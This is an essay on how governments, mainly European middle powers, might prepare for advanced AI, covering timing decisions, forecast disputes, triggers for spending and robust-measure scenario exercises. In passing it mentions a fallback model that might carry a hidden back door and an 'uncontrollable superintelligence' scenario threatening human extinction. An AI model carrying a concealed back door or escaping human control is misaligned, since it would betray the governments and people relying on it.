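People in climate policy have had the same argument for decades. In *Earth in the Balance* (1992), Al Gore called the belief that people can adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness", and for years many campaigners avoided talking about adaptation, such as building sea walls, for fear of weakening the case for cutting emissions. Gore later said he had been wrong not to pursue both.

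Evidence since then gives his earlier fear little support. In *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?* (2015), Carrico and colleagues gave Americans information about adaptation and found little sign that it reduced their support for cutting emissions. In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (2016), Merk and colleagues tested a stronger temptation to neglect emissions cuts. They told some of their German participants about a proposal to cool the planet by spraying particles into the atmosphere, then let all of them buy carbon offsets. Those who had heard about the spraying bought at least as many offsets as those who hadn't.

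Both experiments measured ordinary people's short-term reactions, and finance ministers may behave differently. Spending is a rough guide to what governments do, and adaptation still gets less than a tenth of global climate spending, so it can hardly have crowded out emission cuts. Small island states have done as much as anyone to plan for rising seas, and they also pushed hardest for the 1.5°C limit in the Paris Agreement, which suggests that working out a danger's local effects in detail makes people angrier about it.

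Moral hazard should matter even less for AI in countries that don't build frontier systems. Germany emits carbon, so its emissions might rise if Germans worried less about climate change. But Portugal has no frontier developer that would become more reckless because Portuguese hospitals had better backups. At most, its government might argue less forcefully for testing and treaties, and people already dispute whether such arguments achieve anything.

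Narayanan and Kapoor see the opposite danger, that efforts to keep powerful AI in few hands draw attention away from defences closer to where attacks take place. Climate research doesn't settle this either, but governments seem to find it easier to announce a rule for OpenAI than to replace computers in two hundred clinics.

Preparing and preventing do conflict over open-weight models. A country that holds one as a fallback has reason to want developers to keep releasing them. Narayanan and Kapoor list open releases among the measures that would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. A treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted would stop the training of large new models, including open-weight ones. A government might oppose such a treaty to preserve its supply of fallback models, even though the treaty would protect its people. It could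 reduce that conflict by deciding in advance to give up new open-weight models in return for a halt that other countries could verify.

### Which states can do without a separate plan

Cost is the only decisive objection to a separate national plan, and it is decisive only for the poorest countries. Malawi, for example, should keep its backups, take free warnings from abroad, join a regional team if someone else pays most of the cost, and spend its own money on health and schools. This advice would change if Malawi put many more of its public services online, or if rich countries offered money that it could not spend on nurses instead.

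Free-riding is often the right policy for small rich states such as Malta or Iceland. Neither needs to test frontier models or fund its own safety research. Each still has to patch its own networks and needs someone responsible for securing early access when a developer or an ally offers it. A short plan, a few officials and a formal arrangement with a larger neighbour would be enough.

Denmark, the Netherlands and South Korea have more to lose and more people to assign to planning, and they should plan despite these objections. But the objections do rule out much of what these countries might otherwise buy. They should not fund anything justified only by a chief executive's forecast, or programmes that duplicate research other countries will publish anyway. Most of the remaining money belongs in ordinary budgets for health, electricity and cyber defence. Finland already has emergency stockpiles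 and holds regular exercises with private companies, so it may only need to add a chapter to its existing plans. A country that has neglected these preparations would have to begin with work that has little to do with AI.

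## Whether to act now or wait

Denmark could accept that it needs a plan for AI and still put off most of the spending until it is clearer how AI will develop. People disagree about how long it can safely wait. Those who expect AI to spread about as fast as electricity did think governments will see most changes coming, while some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research in 2027.

Waiting has value because a government may learn that a threat is smaller than it feared, or that a cheaper measure works as well, while it can still spend the money on something else. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that keeping a choice open is worth something when more information is coming and one of the options is permanent. They were writing about wild land, which a developer can still build on next year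 but nobody can restore once it is built on. Similarly, a government cannot get its money back if it builds a data centre it turns out not to need.

Waiting for warning signs loses value when a measure takes longer to put in place than the time between the warning and the harm, because the government would finish too late.

### A worked example

Let *p* be the probability of some AI-related shock and *L* the loss it would cause. A programme of preparation costs *c*, takes *t* years and averts a share *r* of the loss. On average, acting now is worth

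*p* × *r* × *L* − *c*

A government that waits spends the money only if it sees a reliable sign, *w* years before the shock. If the programme protects the country in proportion to how much of it is finished, waiting is worth

*p* × (*r* × *L* × *w*/*t* − *c*)

as long as *w* is no greater than *t*.

A hypothetical economy of 500 billion, about the size of Austria's, faces a 10% chance of a shock that would cost 25 billion. A three-year programme costing 0.3 billion would avert 20% of the loss. Acting now is worth 0.2 billion. Waiting is worth about 0.14 billion with one year's warning and 0.30 billion with two. The two choices are worth the same with about 1.4 years' warning.

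Waiting saves the government 0.27 billion on average, because it avoids the cost of the programme in the 90% of cases where no shock comes. If a shock comes with one year's warning, a government that waited loses two-thirds of the protection, worth 0.33 billion on average, so acting now is better. With two years' warning it loses a third, worth about 0.17 billion, so waiting is better.

The result also depends heavily on *p*, the chance of the shock. If *p* is 5%, acting now loses 0.05 billion, and waiting is better even with one year's warning. Acting now is better only if *p* is above about 8% with one year's warning, or above about 15% with two years' warning.

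### What the example leaves out

Real warning signs are unreliable. Suppose two years' warning comes before only 70% of shocks, and the government also spends the money on a false alarm in 20% of cases where no shock is coming. The value of waiting then falls from 0.30 billion to 0.16 billion, less than the value of acting now.

The example also assumes that completing a third of a programme gives a third of the protection. This is roughly true of replacing old computers in hospitals, but not of building a data centre, which is useless if only a third of it is built.

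Some measures are useful even if the shock never comes. If better network security recovered half its cost by preventing ordinary ransomware attacks, acting now would be worth 0.10 billion at a 5% chance of the shock, which is more than waiting would be worth with a year's warning.

Some losses are permanent, such as deaths or the publication of a whole country's medical records. *L* should include the harm they cause in all later years. A government may also reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid a loss it could not recover from, as people do when they insure their homes against fire.

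Finally, even if the government acts today, a shock may come before the programme is finished. If it came in one year, a three-year programme started now would be only a third complete and, at a 10% chance of a shock, would lose about 0.13 billion on average. Forecasts of a very early shock therefore strengthen the case for measures that a government can complete within months and weaken it for slower projects.

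### How far apart the forecasts are

Some of the largest possible shocks depend on AGI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, under which the AI had to outperform most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying the 80% by the 25% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047.

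The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects far faster progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, unless developers deliberately slow down. That is a higher probability for the next 13 months than the median expert gave for the next 13 years.

Part of the gap comes from timing, because the survey closed six months before METR published a report on Anthropic that alarmed many forecasters. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that its AI was improving about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure between 1.3 and 3 times the old pace. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes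 that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the best argument against forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soonest. He uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google work with AI. At 80% reliability, the models completed tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long. If the length of real tasks that models can complete doubled every six months, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of only two and a half years. But Naam also finds that this length grew much more slowly at OpenAI between June and October than the forecasts implied.

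Access depends on how many developers there will be, which is a separate uncertainty. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, asked more than 350 people whether two or three actors would be able to build frontier AI in 2035, or dozens. They split 46% to 54%, and only 10% gave an answer near the middle. Most respondents were foreign policy specialists in North America, so their views on the technology deserve limited weight. A government can't get a reliable *p* for a cut-off from people who disagree this much.

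### How earlier forecasts fared

Early predictions about AI were often far too optimistic. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes two by founders of the field. Herbert Simon claimed in 1965 that machines would do any human work within twenty years, and Marvin Minsky claimed in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Because the archive collects only failures, it cannot show how often forecasters are wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts successes too, but it covers only five settled predictions, one of which came true, and they are drawn from the most prominent claims.

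More recent forecasts have instead mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months usually took six to 18. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

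But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. A planner therefore has reason to expect new hacking abilities sooner than the median expert does, without assuming that jobs will disappear as quickly.

Forecasts also change faster than budgets. In 2020, the median forecast on the prediction platform Metaculus put AGI about 50 years away. By late 2024 it had moved to 2031, according to the Centre for Future Generations. Many forecasters moved their dates later during 2025. That November, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that a lot of policy needed rethinking now that even the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, expected a longer wait. But FutureSearch found that everyone it tracked who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 made it earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026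 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

Even the people who build these forecasting models can be surprised. In August 2026, the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that the group inferred from METR's report in November. A government that set its budget by the latest forecast would have cut spending in late 2025 and started restoring it a few months later.

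### How much warning there was in 2026

Foreign customers had no warning of the American order of June 2026. Shortly after midnight in Washington that night, ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) was already reporting that the models were offline. Even officials who had followed the dispute from the start had only a few days to prepare. Organisations had about a day to prepare for the PHP flaws.

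Governments had more warning of AI that criminals can use for hacking. Public tests in April showed what the best closed models could do, and similar abilities take time to reach open-weight models. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the best Chinese models about four months behind on one index of general ability. They suspected the true gap was larger, because they saw no Chinese equivalent of Mythos Preview that August. A government that followed the tests therefore had at least a few months' warning.

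Governments get the most warning of lost income. Hiring of young French workers in occupations exposed to AI has been falling since late 2022, while total employment has not clearly fallen, so a finance ministry has probably had several years to draft a response.

Governments outside the United States may also be unable to see the earliest signs of acceleration. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably conclude that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old pace. The acceleration became clear only when METR included models that Anthropic was using internally. A Danish official could not have made that comparison and still cannot read the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

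### How long preparations take

Hiring a capable team takes about a year even in good conditions. In April 2023, with strong support from the prime minister, Britain announced the task force that became its AI Security Institute. The institute published its first model test results in May 2024. A country with fewer AI researchers and lower public salaries would probably need longer.

By Leicht's benchmark, a large data centre takes 18 to 24 months where building is quick. The EU's programme will need more than three years. Companies can go faster, as Elon Musk's xAI did in 2024 when it got a cluster of 100,000 chips running in an old Memphis factory in 122 days, partly powered by gas turbines. Few European towns would allow that. A government centre for sensitive work also needs vetted staff and protection against spies, and the largest clusters may need new power stations.

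Laws are often slower still. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. A parliament can move much faster in an emergency. Britain's Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days in March 2020, partly because officials had already drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic.

The time needed varies more for networks. An office can install an urgent patch in a day if it knows where the software is running, but replacing equipment takes years. In July 2020 the British government told telecoms companies to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

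A country may well have enough warning of lost income to wait before acting. It has only months of warning for cyberattacks, while the work needed on old equipment takes years. If an order cuts off its access to advanced AI, it can rely only on a fallback that already works that day.

### What it costs to be early

Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason. It spent more than ¥50 billion, mostly on specialised machines and software for logical inference. Ordinary computers became faster and cheaper in the meantime, and hardly anyone adopted the Japanese ones. The planners were right that AI would matter, but they were decades early and chose the wrong method.

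A company can also choose the right technology and still lose its money. In August 2000 Spain's Telefónica and Finland's Sonera jointly paid about €8.4 billion for a German licence to run a third-generation mobile network. They gave up in 2002, before building the network. People did start using the internet constantly on their phones, but mostly after 2007.

AI hardware is especially risky to buy early, because software keeps getting more efficient. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the computing power developers need to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. A job that needs €100 million of chips today might need €25 million worth in 16 months at the same chip prices. These savings help a country that wants a fixed ability, such as summarising hospital letters, but not one that wants to train a frontier model, because the computing power used for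 that has grown about fivefold a year.

The Dutch government has chosen to wait on this kind of spending. It is putting €71 million into an AI facility in Groningen but has declined to help pay for the EU's much larger centres, as Techzine's *Dutch take a wait-and-see approach to AI gigafactories* reports. It plans to buy computing power from centres elsewhere in Europe when Dutch users need it. State secretary Willemijn Aerdts told parliament that it was uncertain how many users would need it soon, and the country is already short of space and grid capacity.

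Waiting makes sense for training capacity, which the Netherlands may never need and can probably rent. It is riskier for the capacity the country would need if it lost access to American models. In a long cut-off, German, French and Dutch hospitals would all need the same European computers at once, and the countries that had helped pay for them would probably get priority. The Netherlands could reduce that risk by paying a yearly fee to reserve a fixed amount of emergency capacity, which would cost far less than a share in a centre.

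### Slow steps now, expensive steps later

The slowest parts of a project are often not the most expensive. Drafting a law, vetting staff or getting a grid connection can take years but costs little compared with chips and buildings. A government can do this work now and hold back most of the money until it sees a sign that it should spend it.

Suppose that in the worked example, permits, designs and recruitment take the first half of the three years and cost 0.03 billion of the 0.3 billion. If the government completes these steps in advance, it needs only a year and a half to finish once a sign comes. The values, in billions, are then as follows.

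| | 10% chance, one year's warning | 10% chance, two years' warning | 5% chance, one year's warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| Wait | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Cheap steps now, the rest on a sign | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

Taking the cheap steps first is the best choice in all three cases, even though those steps give no protection by themselves. At a 10% chance, it stops being the best choice if the warning is shorter than about nine months, because the government then cannot finish enough of the work. A basic fallback for losing access therefore has to be ready in advance.

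The advantage depends on the slow part being cheap. If the first half of the work cost half the money, doing that half early would be worth only about 0.17 billion with one year's warning, and acting now would be better.

London's flood defences are an example of this approach. Under its Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published in 2012, the Environment Agency maintains the existing walls, sets aside land and tracks indicators such as sea level. It does not have to choose a replacement for the Thames Barrier until about 2040. The agency arrived at that date by working back from when London will need new defences, allowing for the decades it takes to build them.

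For AI, the cheap steps could include listing every public service that depends on a foreign model. Some of these dependencies may be hard to find. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for internal tools that passed requests to the suspended models without their users knowing. A ministry could do the same before the next order. It could also draft tax changes, agree emergency contracts for computing power and apply for a grid connection. Measures that work well across many possible futures are the natural ones to start with.

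The approach also avoids relying on one date. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks there is a slightly less than even chance that AI will be able to take over AI research in 2027. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that date allows, or if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later.

### Three possible triggers

A trigger is an event that a government decides in advance will lead to specific spending. To be useful, it has to be something officials can check without a developer's permission, and it has to happen early enough for the spending to help. "AGI has arrived" would be a poor trigger, because experts could argue for years about whether it had happened. METR's estimate of the speed of research at Anthropic would not be much better while the company can redact the evidence.

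For cyber defence, the trigger could be an open-weight model breaking into Zero Energy, the hardened test network built by Britain's AI Security Institute, in at least half of its attempts. A government would then release money to replace unsupported systems in hospitals and power companies. It could ask the institute to test each leading open-weight model as soon as it appears, since anyone can download it. Closed models already break in every time, so if open-weight models are only a few months behind, one could reach the threshold in the first half of 2027. The government should have its list of systems to replace ready before then.

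For access, the trigger could be a second American order that stops foreigners from using a released model, or the introduction of nationality checks by two of the largest American developers. Either event would activate the emergency contract for computing power. Nationality checks would be the more useful sign, because they might come months before another order. The June order was a letter to one company, so officials should not expect to learn of the next one from an official journal. They could read each new version of the developers' terms and run a small program that sends every important model a request once an hour from a government office.

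Income changes slowly enough for officials to wait for several quarters of data. Suppose the country in the worked example required large employers to report their payments to foreign AI providers. The government could plan to bring its draft tax changes and hiring subsidies to parliament once these payments pass 1 billion a year, or 0.2% of output, and wages in the most exposed occupations have fallen behind those in other occupations for four quarters in a row. The tax authority could track wages through monthly payroll records. Comparing occupations would help separate the effect of AI from that of a recession, which usually hurts both groups.

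A badly chosen trigger can be expensive. Before 2009, Britain had contracts for influenza vaccine that took effect when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. The organisation defined a pandemic by how widely a new virus had spread, and it declared one in June 2009. The virus turned out to be mild for most people, and Britain was left with millions of doses it did not need. A trigger for AI could go wrong in the same way if it were based on a test of models' abilities that had little to do with the country's own systems. Officials could guard against this by releasing a tenth of the money when the trigger is met and the rest after a month's review.

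Ministers may also ignore a trigger, because it is easy to postpone spending on a threat that has not hurt anyone yet. The storm barrier near Rotterdam avoids this problem because a computer closes it when the forecast water level reaches three metres above the Dutch reference level. Few parliaments would release public money automatically because of a test result, but they could approve the money in advance and require ministers to explain in public why they had not used it.

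## Measures that hold up in several futures, and what governments have done

A government that distrusts every forecast of AI can look for robust measures, which do acceptably well in every future considered, even if they are the best choice in none. Planners who instead prepare for the most likely future choose whatever works best in it and accept a worse result if they are wrong.

An invented example shows the difference. A government has €100 million to spend on one of three programmes, and the table gives the net benefit of each in millions of euros.

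| | AI progress stalls | Good models stay open to all | No access to foreign models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidise companies that adopt AI | 300 | 500 | −50 |
| Build a large data centre | −200 | 50 | 700 |
| Repair networks and keep a fallback model | 100 | 250 | 350 |

If the government thinks good models will probably stay open, it will subsidise adoption. The repair programme is not the best choice in any future, but it is the only one that never loses money. It also limits regret, which is the gap between a choice's result and the best result available in the same future. Regret could reach 750 for the subsidies and 500 for the data centre, but at most 350 for the repairs.

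The repair programme is safer, but if the chance of a stall is 30%, it is best on average only when the chance of losing access is between about 36% and 42%. Below that range the subsidies do better, and above it the data centre does. A government that knew the odds would therefore usually do better to choose the subsidies or the data centre. But nobody can know the odds that precisely, as the even split among Brandt and Segal's experts suggests.

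RAND researchers Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out a full version of the method in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They used a computer to test policies against a very large number of futures, then searched for the ones in which a promising policy failed. That search is easy to skip, but it matters because a table of three futures can't show how a policy would perform in a fourth. For example, the repair programme might look much worse if the fallback model turned out to contain a hidden back door.

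### Twenty measures for Europe

The Centre for Future Generations used a simpler version of the method in *AI Preparedness*, which tests measures against five futures:

- Plateau: progress slows, open-weight models spread, and Europe narrows the gap.
- Big AI: progress continues at its current pace, but only a few companies can afford to take part.
- Arms Race: the United States and China compete, tighten export controls and neglect safety.
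- Diplomacy: a serious accident, or strong evidence of catastrophic risk, brings governments together to negotiate standards and perhaps a pause.
- Takeoff: AI systems automate all research on AI and improve faster and faster.

The centre began with more than forty candidate measures, mostly from its own earlier research. Seven staff members separately scored each one from 1 to 3 for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty. They also noted the futures in which it would be especially valuable or might backfire, said how confident they were in recommending it, and picked their ten favourites. The centre kept the twenty measures that did well across the futures, giving extra weight to confidence and top-ten votes. It flagged a measure as potentially controversial if three or more evaluators saw serious drawbacks in a particular future.

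Six of the twenty received the highest score for urgency.

| Measure | Political feasibility | Difficulty | Future in which it matters least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unify EU capital markets | Low | High | Plateau |
| Hire AI experts into government at close to industry pay | Medium | High | Plateau |
| Create zones where companies can build data centres quickly | Medium | Medium | Plateau |
| Use AI to defend critical infrastructure | High | Medium | Plateau |
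| Fund research on making models harder to misuse | Medium | High | Big AI |
| Fund basic research on AI safety | High | Low | Plateau |

Five of the six measures matter least in the Plateau scenario, so a government that expects progress to slow has less reason to hurry with them. The centre considers the other measure, research on preventing misuse, critical in Plateau because open-weight models would be everywhere. Safety research and cyber defence seem to offer the most benefit for the effort, since the centre thinks both are politically easy and neither is very hard to carry out.

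Its advice on cyber defence is also its most specific. European governments would control the whole development of the AI they use for the most sensitive work, adapt allied or open models for work of moderate risk, and buy ordinary commercial products for everything else. A cut-off would then mostly affect work that can wait. The centre warns that AI used for defence is a target too, because an attacker who compromised it would be inside the system meant to keep attackers out.

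### Weaknesses in the scoring

The ranking is not entirely firm, because *AI Preparedness* lists the six urgent measures in the table in its summary but a different six in its conclusion. The second list leaves out hiring experts and preventing misuse, and adds simpler digital regulation and stronger leverage over semiconductors, both of which scored lower for urgency. The conclusion still calls the lack of AI expertise in national governments an urgent gap, so it is unclear how highly the centre ranks hiring.

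Seven evaluators from one organisation also provide less information than seven independent ones. If any two evaluators' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the average of all seven is about as informative as the average of 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.5) = 1.75 independent scores. The true correlation is unknown, but the evaluators work together and helped to write the five futures, so they probably share many assumptions. The centre acknowledges that the scores are subjective and calls them indicative.

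More seriously, the scores leave out cost. The centre describes each measure's value in the five futures with words such as "critical", "useful" or "less urgent". In its twenty descriptions, it never mentions a future in which the measure would do more harm than good, and it never adds up what all twenty measures would cost. In the invented example above, the data centre would also have looked robust if the table had used "critical" instead of 700 and "less urgent" instead of −200.

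The centre tells governments to adopt all twenty measures, because it thinks missing parts would undermine the whole. This warning seems exaggerated. The centre admits that its scoring does not capture how the measures depend on each other, and a hospital can use AI to find flaws in its network whether or not Europe unifies its capital markets. A plan that needed every measure would be fragile, since even if each had an independent 90% chance of going ahead, the chance of getting all twenty would be 12%.

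Governments would consider some of these measures even without advanced AI. The European Commission, for example, published its first plan for a capital markets union in 2015, long before frontier AI was a concern in Brussels. Good measures can have several justifications, and one that helps regardless of AI is robust almost by definition. But a government cannot cite such a measure as evidence that planning for AI is worthwhile.

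The list is also hard to use outside the EU. Uruguay could hire a few experts, protect its networks and prepare its tax system, but it has no single market to complete and no company like ASML to protect.

### Carnegie's four worlds

In October 2026, Winter-Levy and his colleagues built a more systematic set of four possible futures by combining two variables, the speed of progress at the frontier and the frontier premium.

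If progress is fast and the premium is large, the result is a scenario called Chokepoint World. One company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy, because better performance takes enormous computing power and developers have learned to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. The United States keeps its lead in chips and pulls further ahead of China. Its security agencies then press for tight limits on who can use the best models. Some agencies of allied governments might get access, but the public would not. For some middle powers, the best strategy is to control something that American AI companies need.

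Winter-Levy and his colleagues describe three other worlds. In Tiered Access, progress is slow and the premium large, so a country needs a good place on the American list of trusted users and has time to negotiate one. In Transform or Die, progress is fast and the premium small. Powerful AI is available almost everywhere, and the danger is that a country changes too slowly. A health service that takes five years to approve a new tool would fall far behind one that takes six months. In Adopt for Advantage, progress is slow and the premium small, so a country can follow RUSI's advice and concentrate on putting ordinary models to work.

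The four worlds are not equally likely. Winter-Levy and his colleagues point out that if progress comes from ever more computing power, it may be both fast and hard to copy. If each variable had an even chance of being high and the two were independent, each world would have a 25% chance. If the variables instead had a correlation of 0.5, Chokepoint World and Adopt for Advantage would each have a 37.5% chance and the other two 12.5% each. Conditions could also shift from one world to another, so a government that had prepared perfectly for one might have to start again.

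Their main finding is that leverage at a chokepoint in the supply chain is valuable in almost every technological future, and most valuable where AI most threatens the economic and political standing of middle powers. When the right choice is unclear, they advise governments to keep their options open, gather information and hedge against the most dangerous futures. They also defend some large bets, such as the electric vehicle infrastructure that China built in the 2010s.

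### Are chokepoints a robust measure?

The two exercises agree on the value of a strong position in the AI supply chain. The Centre for Future Generations considers semiconductor leverage most valuable in its Arms Race and Big AI futures, where the best systems would be hardest to access, and at least somewhat useful in the other three. Chatham House recommends that middle powers with existing industrial strengths specialise in one part of the supply chain. The agreement is encouraging but not independent, since everyone working on the subject knows the story of ASML.

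That story also shows how long a chokepoint takes to build. ASML began working on extreme ultraviolet machines in the late 1990s, and phones with chips made on them went on sale in 2019. Leverage is most valuable in Chokepoint World, but progress there is so fast that it also leaves the least time to acquire leverage, and a country that started today would probably be too late. Protecting an existing chokepoint is therefore a robust measure for the Netherlands or South Korea, while Portugal would be making a bet if it tried to create one.

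Even a country that already controls a chokepoint may not be able to rely on it. Leicht still thinks leverage and access deals are the best hope for American allies, but he warns that they will not work in every scenario. He argues that economic interests cannot reliably restrain a US administration that acts on domestic concerns and short-term effects. The June order supports his argument, since it also cut off South Korea's chip makers.

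Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, attacks Leicht's related proposal that Europe combine its industrial data and expertise with American frontier models. She thinks this would lead to further capture by American companies. The danger is real if a German machine builder gives an American laboratory the production data that made the builder worth dealing with. It is smaller if the builder keeps the data and lets the model use it only under contract, though such contracts are hard to police.

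*AI Preparedness* suggests ways to make leverage more targeted. European governments could restrict access to joint research, licences or the maintenance of machines already sold, instead of halting exports. An EU fund would compensate companies for lost sales, and decisions by qualified majority would make it harder to pressure a single country. These ideas would make a threat more credible, but Dutch ministers would have to give other governments a say over their country's most important company.

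### Futures that each exercise leaves out

Different choices of variables produce different futures. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four, based on two variables: whether AI models become interchangeable and how much capital a newcomer needs. In Generic AI, models are cheap to make and about equally good, like medicines whose patents have expired. In Brent Crude AI, models are interchangeable but so expensive to produce that only giant companies can make them. In Specialized Frontiers, there are many leading models, each in its own niche. The fourth, Big AI, is much like the future of the same name among the Centre for Future Generations' five.

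None of the centre's five futures combines fast progress with cheap models that nearly match the best ones, although late 2026 looks rather like that. Carnegie's grid includes that combination but not an international pause, because neither of its variables is political. Only Gahntz considers a world in which a small country might lead in some narrow kind of AI.

A measure that does well in all three sets deserves more confidence than one that does well in only one. Hiring people who understand AI models passes this test, because a government in any of these worlds needs to know which one it is in. Repairing networks faster also passes, because criminals attack them in every future. The ability to switch between AI suppliers is almost as widely useful. It would save money in Brent Crude AI, give access to specialised models in Specialized Frontiers and limit the damage from a cut-off in Chokepoint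 World. It would help less in Big AI, where there would be no comparable supplier to switch to. A national data centre for training large models fails the test because it would waste money in Generic AI.

Negotiating early for access to advanced AI may also hold up in several futures. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes American leadership as giving the United States a narrow and probably shrinking window to shape how AI spreads. If American officials agree, they have more reason to offer foreign governments good terms now than they will later. An access agreement would be worth little if models became cheap, but negotiating one would take only a few months of diplomats' time.

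### Britain's lead in understanding frontier AI

In December 2025, the Centre for Future Generations and RAND Europe published an assessment of Europe's readiness for AGI, based on about 300 publications. They judged how well governments understand frontier AI, how strong Europe's position is in the AI supply chain, and whether its strategies have enough money and coordination. They concluded that Europe is not adequately prepared.

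Britain did best at understanding AI. Its AI Security Institute began with £100 million (about €113 million) and was exempt from the usual civil service rules on hiring and pay. It had a team of leading researchers within three months. The government pledged another £240 million in 2025. According to a government source, at least 300 people in the institute and its parent department were working on AI policy or tracking the technology.

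The EU AI Office started with €46 million, or about 10 cents per resident, compared with about €1.65 in Britain, even though the Office has to enforce a law. These figures slightly understate the EU's capacity because its member countries have their own experts too, but France had assembled its institute from existing bodies, which critics thought would lead to rivalry, and Germany had no equivalent. The AI Office could not pay as well or hire as quickly as Britain could, and it had no authority over national security. It has since gained the power to fine developers, which makes its shortage of experts more serious.

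The assessment suggests that Britain's expertise helped it to host the first AI summit, test leading American models and secure an agreement on £31 billion of investment in AI infrastructure. Testing is the most convincing example, because companies are unlikely to submit a model to people who could not understand it. The investors probably had other reasons for choosing Britain.

The figures on Europe's competitive position need more care. The estimate that Europe hosts about 5% of the world's AI computing power comes from a dataset that covers only 10–20% of AI supercomputers and overrepresents government machines. The lag of 6 to 12 months describes a single Mistral model, which scored 75.3% on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning while an Anthropic model scored 88%. Both companies have since released newer models.

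Neither figure is a good measure of how ready a country is for harm. Iceland will never host 5% of the world's AI computing power, but it could still have well-protected hospitals and a good fallback model.

The Centre for Future Generations' main recommendation was for the president of the European Commission to order another report. It wanted a lead author of the highest political standing to deliver it within about six months, on the model of Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. A famous author can get a report attention, but a year after Draghi's came out, a Brussels think tank counted only about 11% of its recommendations as fully implemented.

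Commissioned reports can also become outdated quickly. *AI Preparedness* complains that a Dutch government advisory council spent three and a half years on a 500-page study of AI that did not mention large language models and came out three weeks before ChatGPT. But the original Dutch edition appeared in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT, which makes the omission more understandable. Even so, a government with its own experts can ask them new questions every week.

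### A day of scenarios in Ottawa

Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, hosted a workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025 to discuss what AI could mean for national security. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from industry. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the workshop and its results.

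The organisers varied how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. They then chose five scenarios for 2030.

| Scenario | Main danger | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall: little progress, but better control | Misuse | Encourage adoption, strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice: advanced AI, short of AGI | People gradually lose their role in decisions | Manage disruption, coordinate regulation |
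| Hypercompetition: several controllable superintelligences | War between their owners | International cooperation to prevent conflict |
| Hyperpower: one controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | International cooperation so that it serves everyone |
| Rogue ASI: uncontrollable superintelligence | Human extinction | International cooperation to stop anyone building it |

The organisers chose the five scenarios to bring out neglected risks, not because they were the most likely, so including superintelligence in three of them was not a forecast. Still, the main finding was that governments must start preparing for the possibility that a company or state builds AGI or superintelligence within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota add that this could happen in as little as one or two years. They do not claim that every participant agreed with the final text.

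The list of responses is a little discouraging for Canada, because in the three most dangerous scenarios everything depends on international cooperation, and Canada cannot make the United States and China cooperate. The workshop suggested that if the leading powers refuse to work together, other governments can lay the foundations for agreements that those powers might join later. Canada could do that under every scenario, although hardly anyone would need the agreements if AI progress stalled.

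The day was also more of a discussion than a rehearsal. A rehearsal would have required the officials to make decisions under time pressure, such as which hospitals should lose their AI service first if computing power ran short. Such an exercise shows who has the authority to decide and which phone numbers are out of date.

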